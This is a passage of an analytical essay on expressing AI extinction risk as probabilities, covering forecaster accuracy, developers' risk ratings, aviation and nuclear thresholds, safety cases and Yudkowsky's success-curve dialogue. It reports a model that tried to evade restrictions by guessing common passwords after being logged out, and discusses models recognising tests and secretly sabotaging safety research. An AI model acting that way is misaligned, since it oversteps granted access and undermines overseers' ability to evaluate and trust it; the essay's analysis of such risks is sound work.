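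The totals are that large because F and G answer different questions in this example, so luck on millions of unrelated events outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical wherever they agreed, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, so a test of only rare events could be far shorter. Large exaggerations would take even fewer questions to detect. For example, if a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

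So with a few hundred suitable questions, researchers could identify people who overestimate rare events in general. The argument about aliens is stronger, because nobody has 300 questions with known answers that resemble human extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They say a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. They also blame the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters have reason to choose the upper end of their range.

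That last point is mostly mistaken. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. Given those beliefs, that is the correct probability, even though it looks high next to 0.01%. The points about selection are more persuasive, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so only overestimates need checking. That may be a fair rule for policy debates, but a reader who wants to know how dangerous AI is has to consider errors in both directions.

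### Numbers as clearer language

Alexander's essay defends giving probabilities for events that cannot be repeated. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with it, since they object only to one use of one kind of forecast. But Alexander's reasons are relevant to their claim that the numbers mislead.

One argument for giving a number is that verbal ratings of AI risk, like other verbal forecasts, cover too wide a range of probabilities. Suppose a team of experts reports that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. They would also call it very unlikely that people will reach Pluto by then, or the Andromeda galaxy, though the last would require overturning known physics. The team could invent more phrases and teach everyone what each one means, but it would be simpler to give a number, such as 5%. A space agency might also plan differently for 5% and 25%, and "unlikely" covers both.

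Alexander also denies that a probability indicates how much its author knows. A person should give heads a 50% chance whether a coin is fair or biased in an unknown direction. They should also give 50% for a process they know nothing about, if someone has divided its results into two groups and arbitrarily labelled one of them "heads". The number describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much work went into it can ask. Ordinary language works the same way. People should answer "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, which many careful studies have examined, and also when asked whether drinking monkey's blood does, which nobody has studied.

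He goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. By the same reasoning, that person would give 50% each to AI killing everyone, AI leaving people alive but powerless, and neither, which adds up to 150%. His coin example avoids this problem because somebody has already fixed two outcomes and hidden which is which. But he only uses the claim to show that people who reject 50% must know something, and he could drop it without losing much.

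The advice to ask the forecaster works in a conversation but not for a number that reaches millions of people through headlines. Within two days, several headlines had left out the speaker or the deadline. MyJoyOnline noted that Hubinger had not explained how AI might wipe people out. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

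In Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say that figure is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They take the story as evidence that people interpret the same numbers in wildly different ways, but it supports Alexander at least as well, because listeners could tell from the 15% that Khan meant something different by "optimist". Without it, they would have assumed that she agreed with other optimists.

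Alexander compares quoting an expert's probability with quoting an expert's belief. Someone who mentions that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe is pointing to his reasons, just as someone who says that climatologists believe in global warming is pointing to theirs. The comparison makes AI forecasts look more reliable than they are, because climatologists mostly agree with each other and have checked their models against decades of measurements. In AI, Scribner found the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who like Bengio is a pioneer of neural networks, called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A reader who sees one of them quoted learns that arguments exist, but has little reason to accept that person's number over the others.

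### What rounding loses

People often complain that nobody could know a probability as exactly as 23%. Alexander answers that studies of superforecasters have found the extra digit informative, meaning that events they rate at 23% happen closer to 23% of the time than to 20%.

If the right probability is p and a forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score worsens by (p − q)². Rounding 23% to 20% therefore adds 0.0009 to an expected score of about 0.177, or half a percent. The difference is small on one question, but a trader who makes thousands of bets would notice it. Researchers need around 700 settled questions to tell whether a forecaster's events happen 23% or 20% of the time.

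The finding about superforecasters doesn't carry over to extinction, because there are no settled questions to score those forecasts against. The estimates also show little sign that a second digit is meaningful. Survey answers cluster on 5% and 10%, and Carlsmith's central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, so rounding his 5.1% to 5% would lose no useful information.

Rounding to a word, or to the nearest familiar percentage, matters more when probabilities are very small. Reporting 1% for a risk of 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.0001, which hardly any test would detect. But the reported risk is ten times too high, and could lead a government to spend ten times as much as it should. For unprecedented AI outcomes, it makes sense to keep the order of magnitude and distrust any further precision.

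### Holding forecasters to account

Professional forecasters often defend giving numbers because doing so puts their reputation at stake. A commentator who says that AI "might well" end in disaster can claim to have been right whatever happens. Forecasters also value seeing how a group's estimate changes over time. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined estimate was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January, when President Biden was calling an invasion a distinct possibility, and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on the 24th. A reader following the commentary over those weeks would have had trouble telling whether the danger was growing or by how much.

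The Ukraine question resolved within weeks, and forecasts changed in response to troop movements and diplomacy. For AI extinction, the deadline is years away and people disagree about what counts as a sign of it. Survival until 2036 would be very weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate, so forecasters have to be judged on nearer events, such as whether AI systems reach particular abilities by the predicted dates or resist attempts to correct them.

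Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academic forecasting of extinction, or to companies using it privately, and they want governments to use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They do warn about how such questions define success. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which the question defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96% but thought the definition so weak that the forecast meant little for policy, since exam results do not even show whether AI will replace workers. They would prefer forecasts of changes in employment or of military spending on AI, although these are harder to define.

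They also want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing this and say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' numbers. Hubinger's post would not meet this standard either.

### Justifying costly rules, and the number implied by refusing

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an accurate estimate might not be enough to justify a restrictive policy, because the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Small companies and researchers would bear much of the burden, and the government would owe them a better explanation than "a forecaster said 10%". A government can justify a limit on factory emissions with measurements, but officials cannot explain a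 probability if the forecasters who produced it cannot.

This is the most distinctive part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because it doesn't depend on the numbers being wrong. But people who would die in a catastrophe have an interest in freedom too. A company that builds a system that might kill them is imposing a risk on them based on its own controversial belief that the system is safe enough, which they can reasonably reject. A rule that favors freedom whenever the evidence is disputed requires less justification for endangering these people than for burdening developers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a law uses force and a risk does not. That reply is weaker if the risk is large, so the argument still depends partly on the size of the risk.

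The usual objection to refusing to give a number, which Keynes and Knight also faced, is that any decision implies one. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk, and to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One commenter on their essay asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high, and added that people who call forecasts unreliable can hardly be confident that restrictions would increase it. "Negligible" and "increase" are both claims about probability, made without the figures needed to check them.

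The objectors are right that these claims need support, but wrong that every decision reveals a hidden estimate. A jury may acquit a defendant it thinks is 80% likely to be guilty, because the law requires more certainty than that. Similarly, a legislature could refuse to restrict AI because nobody had met the required standard of proof, whatever its members privately believed. Somebody still has to set that standard. Courts demand near certainty because they consider a wrongful conviction much worse than a wrongful acquittal. If failing to act could lead to human extinction, the same reasoning would favour acting on much weaker evidence.

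A second commenter raised a problem for both sides. A decision depends on how much a policy would change the risk, and a single p(doom) leaves that out. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth and everyone was sure that a mission would deflect it. The chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. A forecaster can estimate the risk from an asteroid if people do nothing, but there is no equally clear baseline for AI, since companies already work on controlling their systems in order to sell them. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% includes his guess about how hard everyone will try to prevent the outcome.

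### What the forecast is for

Harford asks what people hope to achieve by exchanging these estimates. Some predictions are small talk, and others are bids for attention or reputation. Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy without much success, but became well known by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or calculated marketing. Someone who states a number without publishing the reasoning behind it has little defence against the charge of marketing, even if he is sincere.

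Harford's best example of a forecast meant to guide decisions comes from a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully predicted how much computing power the world would want, but did not think seriously about what form it would take. In the 1980s and 1990s, much of it went into laptops and games consoles, which the company did not make, so even an exactly correct total could have been no help.

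A p(doom) gives one total for dangers that call for different responses. Someone worried mainly about terrorists using AI to design a virus would restrict who can use the most capable models, and might want laboratories to screen orders for DNA. Someone worried mainly about a system escaping its developers' control would want tests and controls inside the companies before anyone outside had access. They could both say 10% and still disagree about what to do first. A separate probability for each danger would be more useful to a government, even if each were as uncertain as the total.

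Harford doubts that swapping estimates is a good way to begin serious conversations about regulation. The events of September only partly support him, because the number did start conversations. Within days, Axios reported, Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI, and Jones wrote his letter about a treaty. However, the number gave the participants very little information they could use.

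### When 2% and 17% call for the same decision

After the AI Impacts survey, one reader argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance justify much the same policy. Whether that is true depends on what the policy costs and how much risk it removes. A precaution is worth its cost, if expected losses are all that count, when

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost.

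Let everything that a catastrophe would destroy be worth 100 units. The table compares three measures, with invented costs and effects.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit if the risk is 2% | Benefit if the risk is 17% | Worth it when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests | 0.01 | 10% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| Long halt to development | 3 | 50% | 1 | 8.5 | 6% |
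| Permanent ban | 20 | 100% | 2 | 17 | 20% |

Both forecasters should support the tests, which are worth 20 times their cost even at 2%. Both should oppose the permanent ban, because the benefits it would give up outweigh the danger it would remove. They should disagree only about the halt. The reader was therefore right about cheap and very expensive measures, but wrong about those in between, which include many of the proposals people argue over.

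The same table shows which actions looser statements can justify. Hinton's view that the risk is above 1% justifies the tests but does not settle whether the halt is justified. Hubinger's "more than 10%" would justify the halt as well, since any risk above 6% does, but not the ban, because he might mean 11% or 40%.

Beliefs about the policy can matter as much as beliefs about the danger. If the halt removed only a sixth of the risk, perhaps because other countries carried on, it would be worthwhile only when the risk exceeded 18%, so the forecaster at 17% would also oppose it. Two people with the same p(doom) could disagree about a halt if only one of them expects other countries to join.

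If the 2% and 17% forecasters seem equally likely to be right, the average risk is 9.5%, and halting development has an expected gain of 1.75 units after its cost. If a government could find out who was right before deciding, it could halt development only if the risk was 17%, which would raise the expected gain to 2.75 units. The information is therefore worth 1 unit, a hundred times the cost of the safety tests. No study could provide all of that information, but research on how often alignment methods fail might provide some.

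All of these results assume that the loss, though enormous, is finite. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people count every life that might ever exist and so treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss. If the loss were infinite, any chance above zero would justify any finite sacrifice, and the decision would be the same whether the estimate was 2%, 17% or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

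If losses are finite, a government could justify either the tests or the halt without proving that Hubinger is right. For the tests, it would only have to persuade reasonable sceptics that the risk is above 0.1% and that testing would remove a tenth of it. For the halt, it would have to persuade them that the risk is above 6% and that halting would remove half of it, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public explanation much harder to meet.

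## How AI developers state the risk of their own systems

A government explaining the danger from AI to the public could start with what developers publish about their own models, because developers see test results and internal incidents that outside forecasters don't. Anthropic summarizes its findings on misalignment in phrases such as "very low", and OpenAI assigns dangerous abilities to named levels.

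### From "very low" to "low"

A system card is a developer's account of a new model's abilities, safeguards and test results. Anthropic rated the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by its models as "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Neither the first card's section on alignment risk nor the matching passage in the second card's summary gives a probability.

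In the July card, Anthropic rates the risk that an AI system will do something that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It is concerned with systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. A model that secretly sabotaged safety research could fit this description even if no catastrophe followed. In that respect the rating covers more than a p(doom) does, but it leaves out future models and those of other companies.

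That difference explains how one person can accept a "very low" rating and still be very worried. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of this kind. Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, later put the probability of extinction within a decade above 10%.

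Anthropic based its rating of Opus 5 mostly on a comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and did not seem to have more worrying tendencies, so it kept Fable 5's rating. That rating built on Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. This is a sensible way to assess a modest upgrade, but a mistake in the April assessment would carry over to every later model that relied on it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether the tests of another model that Anthropic compared with Mythos Preview measure what they are supposed to measure. It objects that models sometimes recognise a test, and that the AI judges that grade them are very similar to the models under assessment.

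The Opus 5 card does include one relevant frequency. In fewer than 0.01% (100 in a million) of the responses that Anthropic monitored internally, the model tried to get around a restriction or access a service it should not have used. In one case, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic does not think such acts pose much risk, because the model was trying to finish a user's task. Nobody knows how to convert the frequency of these attempts into a chance of catastrophe.

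| Date | Models | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Models in the August Risk Report | Low |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |

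Anthropic changed the rating in August, before Opus 5.5 came out, so the difference between the two Opus cards does not show that the newer model is more dangerous. Anthropic made the change in a Risk Report, which it says covers all its models at the time of publication. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that these included an unreleased model that appears more powerful than Mythos.

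Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains the change. After disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, the company had become less certain of its assessment. It believed that its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation", but chose the higher rating.

This follows the reasoning that Ord and colleagues applied to the Large Hadron Collider, where doubt about a safety argument adds to the risk. Suppose a company's argument implies a 0.1% chance of disaster, and the chance would be 5% if the argument were wrong (both figures are invented). If the company's confidence in the argument drops from 99% to 95%, the overall chance rises from about 0.15% to 0.35%, although the argument still implies a 0.1% chance. Raising the rating was therefore reasonable. But "low" combines the risk that the argument implies with doubt about the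 argument, and a reader who sees only the word cannot separate them.

A low risk rating may be correct even if the published argument does not adequately support it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, concluded that the Risk Report did not adequately support the rating. METR could reach this conclusion without estimating the risk itself.

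### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by what they can do. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements in May, it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

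In August 2026 OpenAI stated that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it named Astra as its first model to reach it. The August wording fits both a 2% and a 90% chance that Astra had the ability. The September announcement removed that ambiguity but did not give a probability of harm. To get one, OpenAI would also have to estimate how likely an attacker is to gain access to the model's full abilities, get past its safeguards and cause serious damage.

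Levels are easier to test than Anthropic's ratings. Testers can check whether a model can break into a well-defended system, at least in a simulation, but no test directly shows that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low". Levels have the disadvantage that two models at the same level can carry very different risks if one is available to everyone and the other only to a few testers.

### Reasons to avoid a number

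Developers have some good reasons to describe risk in words rather than numbers. No AI model has caused a global catastrophe, so there is no failure rate to report, and Yudkowsky's objection to invented numbers would apply to a figure such as 0.3%. Even Karnofsky, who recommends writing down best-guess probabilities, co-wrote the pilot report that stated its conclusion as "very low, but not fully negligible".

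Publishing a number could also create legal trouble. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Anthropic's compliance framework addresses, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a company might still worry about defending a published 0.1% in court when one of its senior researchers has said "more than 10%". The two figures would be answers to different questions, but readers could easily confuse them. None of this shows which reasons influenced Anthropic or OpenAI.

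### What readers make of "unlikely"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office responsible, what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

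Kent described the episode in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and proposed fixed numerical meanings for phrases of probability. "Probably not" would mean about 30%, give or take 10 percentage points, and "almost certainly not" would mean about 7%, give or take five. Some of his colleagues resisted, partly because they thought numbers implied more precision than the evidence allowed, which is still the main objection.

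Later experiments found that publishing a scale does not fully prevent readers from misinterpreting probability phrases. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase it uses for likelihood. Readers tended to choose numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They did better when the sentence gave the range beside the phrase, which any developer with a range in mind could easily do.

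Words can be especially misleading for rare harms. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told patients about possible side effects of their drugs, using either numbers or the standard words in European guidelines, which used "rare" for effects in fewer than one in 1,000 patients. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put its chance at 18% on average. Those who saw a number put it at 2.1%, which was much closer but still far too high. Harris and Corner (2011) found that people also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. Some readers may therefore take a "low" risk of global catastrophe to be far higher than the developer meant.

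The choice of scale matters even more when an argument has several steps. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of the August report, notes that Anthropic set out its reasoning more formally for misalignment than for the other two threats, automated research and chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment argument into eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. Another is that if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

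American intelligence agencies now use "very unlikely" for 5–20%, while the IPCC uses it for 0–10%. If "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the precautions would work, the chance that a model has this hidden flaw and the precautions fail is 2–8% on the first scale and 0–4% on the second. The chance of a catastrophe from this flaw is lower, because the model would also have to attempt something catastrophic and be capable of it, and Anthropic separately argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The company may also mean something much smaller by "very unlikely" than either scale suggests, and a reader who assumes the wrong scale will badly misjudge the argument.

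The support for "very unlikely" is also difficult to assess because it combines four narrower ratings of the hidden flaw, each based on a different kind of evidence. Two of the ratings are "unlikely" and two are "somewhat unlikely". If these phrases mean 15% and 30%, each rating started from even odds, and the four kinds of evidence are independent, multiplying the odds gives a combined probability of about 0.6%. If all four depend on the same underlying evidence, the probability may be no lower than 15%. The correct figure is probably somewhere in between. The evidence is varied, including experience with earlier models, the training process and tests of the finished model, but Anthropic's own staff gathered much of it, so it may not be fully independent.

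A rating on a scale of a few words is also easy to misprint. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The summary had listed alignment risk as "low", but the body of the card listed it as "very low". Two months later, Anthropic switched between the same two ratings to report a real change.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators also describe risk in words, but they attach numbers to them. American and European rules for large aircraft require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

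The number came from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly one in ten of them, or one in every 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 failures capable of causing a catastrophe. Dividing the rate equally among them gives one in a billion per flight hour for each.

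No manufacturer can fly a new design for billions of hours before selling it, so engineers estimate its risk from the failure rates of individual parts. Three backup systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours can together meet the limit, but only if they fail independently, as the three layers of the collider argument also had to. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and its fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls. The crew crash-landed at Sioux City, and 112 people died.

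The nuclear industry can check its limits in a similar way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. By the end of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been one or two such accidents. At least five reactors had suffered one: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This check is rough, because the benchmark is American and most of these reactors were not, but nobody can do even a rough check on a "very low" risk of AI catastrophe.

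Aviation's closest precedent for AI is software. Regulators require stricter development and testing where a software error would be more dangerous, but they do not ask for a probability of failure. Butler and Finelli (1993) explained why testing alone could not establish that software meets the usual limit of one failure per billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine.

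AI companies could collect operating hours much faster than aircraft makers can, because they run many copies of a model at once. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only 60 days after Opus 5, so a long record for one model is less informative about the systems people will soon be using. A more basic problem is that a model, unlike an aircraft pump, may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic found elevated awareness of being tested in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models, and thought it unlikely that this had seriously distorted the results. As long as such distortion remains possible, a million test runs without incident are weaker evidence of safety than the same number of flights.

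### Setting a limit for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, consider limits on risk. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. They think such limits are better founded than limits on abilities, because abilities matter mainly because of the harm they could cause. But they consider risk much harder to measure reliably. They therefore recommend using risk limits to decide which abilities are too dangerous, then mainly using tests of those abilities to decide whether to release a model.

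That division of labour seems right, and it would require companies to say how much risk they accept. If a society accepted an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year from AI catastrophes that each kill at least 800 million people, the chance of such a catastrophe would have to be below about one in 800,000 a year. Even a risk of one in 10,000 a year would be 80 times too high. The expert panel's median of 2% by 2050 works out at about 0.08% a year, more than 600 times the limit. A different tolerance would give a different limit, but without a stated tolerance nobody can tell whether a "low" risk is low enough. A company that calculated Tegmark's Compton constant would also need a tolerance to compare it with.

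### How much confidence to place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. An author begins with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence that a reviewer can challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use such cases to show that a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, which it defines as posing no unacceptable risk. Anthropic's August argument has much the same structure, with its main claims resting on narrower ones.

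A claim like this is either true or false, but a reviewer can rarely be certain which. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) showed how confidence in a claim limits the risk that people can infer from it. Suppose a reviewer has a doubt of x that the probability of failure is below y. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the claim is false, so the overall probability of failure can be as high as

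x + y − xy.

If the reviewer is 99% confident that the chance of disaster is below one in 10,000, the overall risk is at most about 1.01%, nearly all of it from the reviewer's 1% doubt. To keep the overall risk below one in 1,000, the reviewer would need to be about 99.91% confident. Both figures come from Ord and colleagues' formula, using the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a flawed argument always means disaster.

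Justifying a value for x is harder. Engineers have proposed several ways to give each piece of evidence a confidence score and combine the scores into one for the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed these methods and showed that they can produce implausible results. The review also found little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy in ordinary use, because the inventors had mostly offered examples in which the answer looked reasonable.

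In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that an AI system could not help with serious cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but thought that trying could improve the argument. A reviewer who has to choose between 90% and 99% confidence must ask what could make the claim false, and may find a gap that the developer can fix before release.

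## Should a careful AI project expect clear success or clear failure?

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that a project's chance of success often follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The piece is a fictional dialogue about computer security that he also means as a lesson about AI. He places most projects to build something new that must withstand attack far down the flat lower end, where a few repairs barely reduce the chance of failure. Closing a gap in a safety case may therefore add much less to the chance that a system is safe than the few percentage points a developer might naturally expect. A forecaster who accepts this should usually expect clear success or clear failure, meaning a result that somewhat better or worse work would not have changed.

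### The drone company

In the dialogue, an investor, Amber, asks Coral, a security professional, to help a company that has raised $100 million and plans to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, intends to think about security once a prototype works. When Amber worried that somebody might fool the drones into giving away money, he replied that of course nobody would program them to do that. Coral considers the project hopeless.

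Part of her reasoning comes from Yudkowsky's companion dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. A program that accepts one kilobyte of data has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Someone who sent it a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. A program can therefore pass every ordinary test and still fail the first time somebody searches for its weaknesses. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI system could put its own safeguards under similar pressure, because it would search a huge range of possible actions, including many its designers never imagined.

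Coral says many programmers have "ordinary paranoia", meaning they imagine attacks and block them, for example by encrypting the file of users' passwords and hiding the key. But if a computer can decrypt the file, an attacker may trick it into doing so. A programmer with what Coral calls "security mindset" tries not to depend on the file staying secret. She stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check against what a user types but nobody can practically unscramble.

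Such decisions have to come early because they affect every part of the system that an attacker can reach and every part that those parts interact with. Coral thinks security adds at least 50% or two years, whichever is less, to the development time of a novel system. A careful team with the same people and tools as a careless one will therefore finish later, which is a serious problem if the careless team's product can do lasting damage.

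Coral also claims that security mindset is rare, and that people who lack it cannot recognise it in others. Topaz would not know whom to hire, and an adviser sent by his investors would lack the authority to insist on anything expensive. Her evidence is mostly that many websites demand a capital letter and a number in every password, which leads people to choose "Password1!". In the comments on the dialogue, one reader described a medical equipment company that sent a loyal manager to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants and hire good ones. Another reader pointed out that PayPal succeeded largely by fighting fraud, although its founders had not expected it. These companies could learn security after they started because they could survive their early mistakes. Coral's argument is stronger for a project that could not recover from its first serious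 mistake.

### From a million to one to 15%

Amber replies that even raising the company's chance of building secure drones from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against Topaz, and thinks tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. That would raise his chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. She says that if the company's basic situation gave it a 15% chance, it would make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

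Let x be the log-odds of success. The probability of success is then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and the slope of the curve is p(1 − p). The slope is greatest at p = 50%, where it is 0.25, and is close to zero when p is near 0 or 100%. Adding one unit to x multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At x = −7, this raises the chance of success from 0.09% to 0.25%. At x = 0, it raises the chance from 50% to 73%. The upper end is flat too, but extra care there can still remove most of the remaining risk. One more unit takes a project from 99% to 99.6%, which cuts its chance of failure by almost two thirds.

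Any probability can be converted to log-odds, so the formula alone is not evidence about AI or drones. Yudkowsky's substantive claim is that a given amount of work changes x by about the same amount wherever a project starts. That could be wrong, because neglected projects often have some easy improvements left. A month of work might add five units to x at the bottom of the curve and only half a unit in the middle.

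Even if each improvement has the same effect on the odds, improvements may be worth making when the odds of success are low. The table starts with Topaz's odds of a million to one and multiplies them by five at each step.

| Fivefold improvements | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0005% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 9 | 66% |
| 10 | 91% |

The first seven improvements together add only 7 percentage points, and the next two add 59. But the ninth adds so much only because someone has already made the other eight. Someone deciding whether to make the first should therefore consider how likely the rest are to follow. They probably won't follow in Topaz's case, because Topaz resents advice, but they might in a research field that thousands of people may join.

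### Twenty things that all have to work

A curve of roughly this shape could arise if a project has many requirements and fails if any one of them is not met. Suppose there are 20 requirements, all independent. If each has an 80% chance of being met, the project has about a 1% chance of success (0.8²⁰). That chance rises to 12% at 90% each, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%.

This example also suggests why an adviser could do little for Topaz. If all 20 requirements are at 80% and the adviser raises one of them to 99%, the project's chance of success goes from 1.2% to 1.4%. If the other 19 are already at 99%, the same improvement raises it from 66% to 82%, a gain nearly 60 times as large. Raising every requirement from 80% to 90% makes success about ten times as likely. On this model, it makes sense that Coral demands a co-founder with security mindset instead of an adviser.

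The weak point is the assumption that the requirements are independent, which also causes errors in the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose half of all teams are excellent and meet each requirement 99% of the time, while the other half are poor and meet each one only 61% of the time. The average is still 80%, but an excellent team has an 82% chance of meeting all 20 requirements and a poor one has almost none. Someone who can't tell which kind of team is running the project should give it about a 41% chance of success, rather than the 1% that independence implies.

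That result undermines Coral's pessimism about an unknown team but supports the idea of clear success or clear failure. Hardly any team in this example has a chance close to 41%, which is the average across one group that will probably succeed and another that almost certainly won't.

### Uncertainty about the starting point

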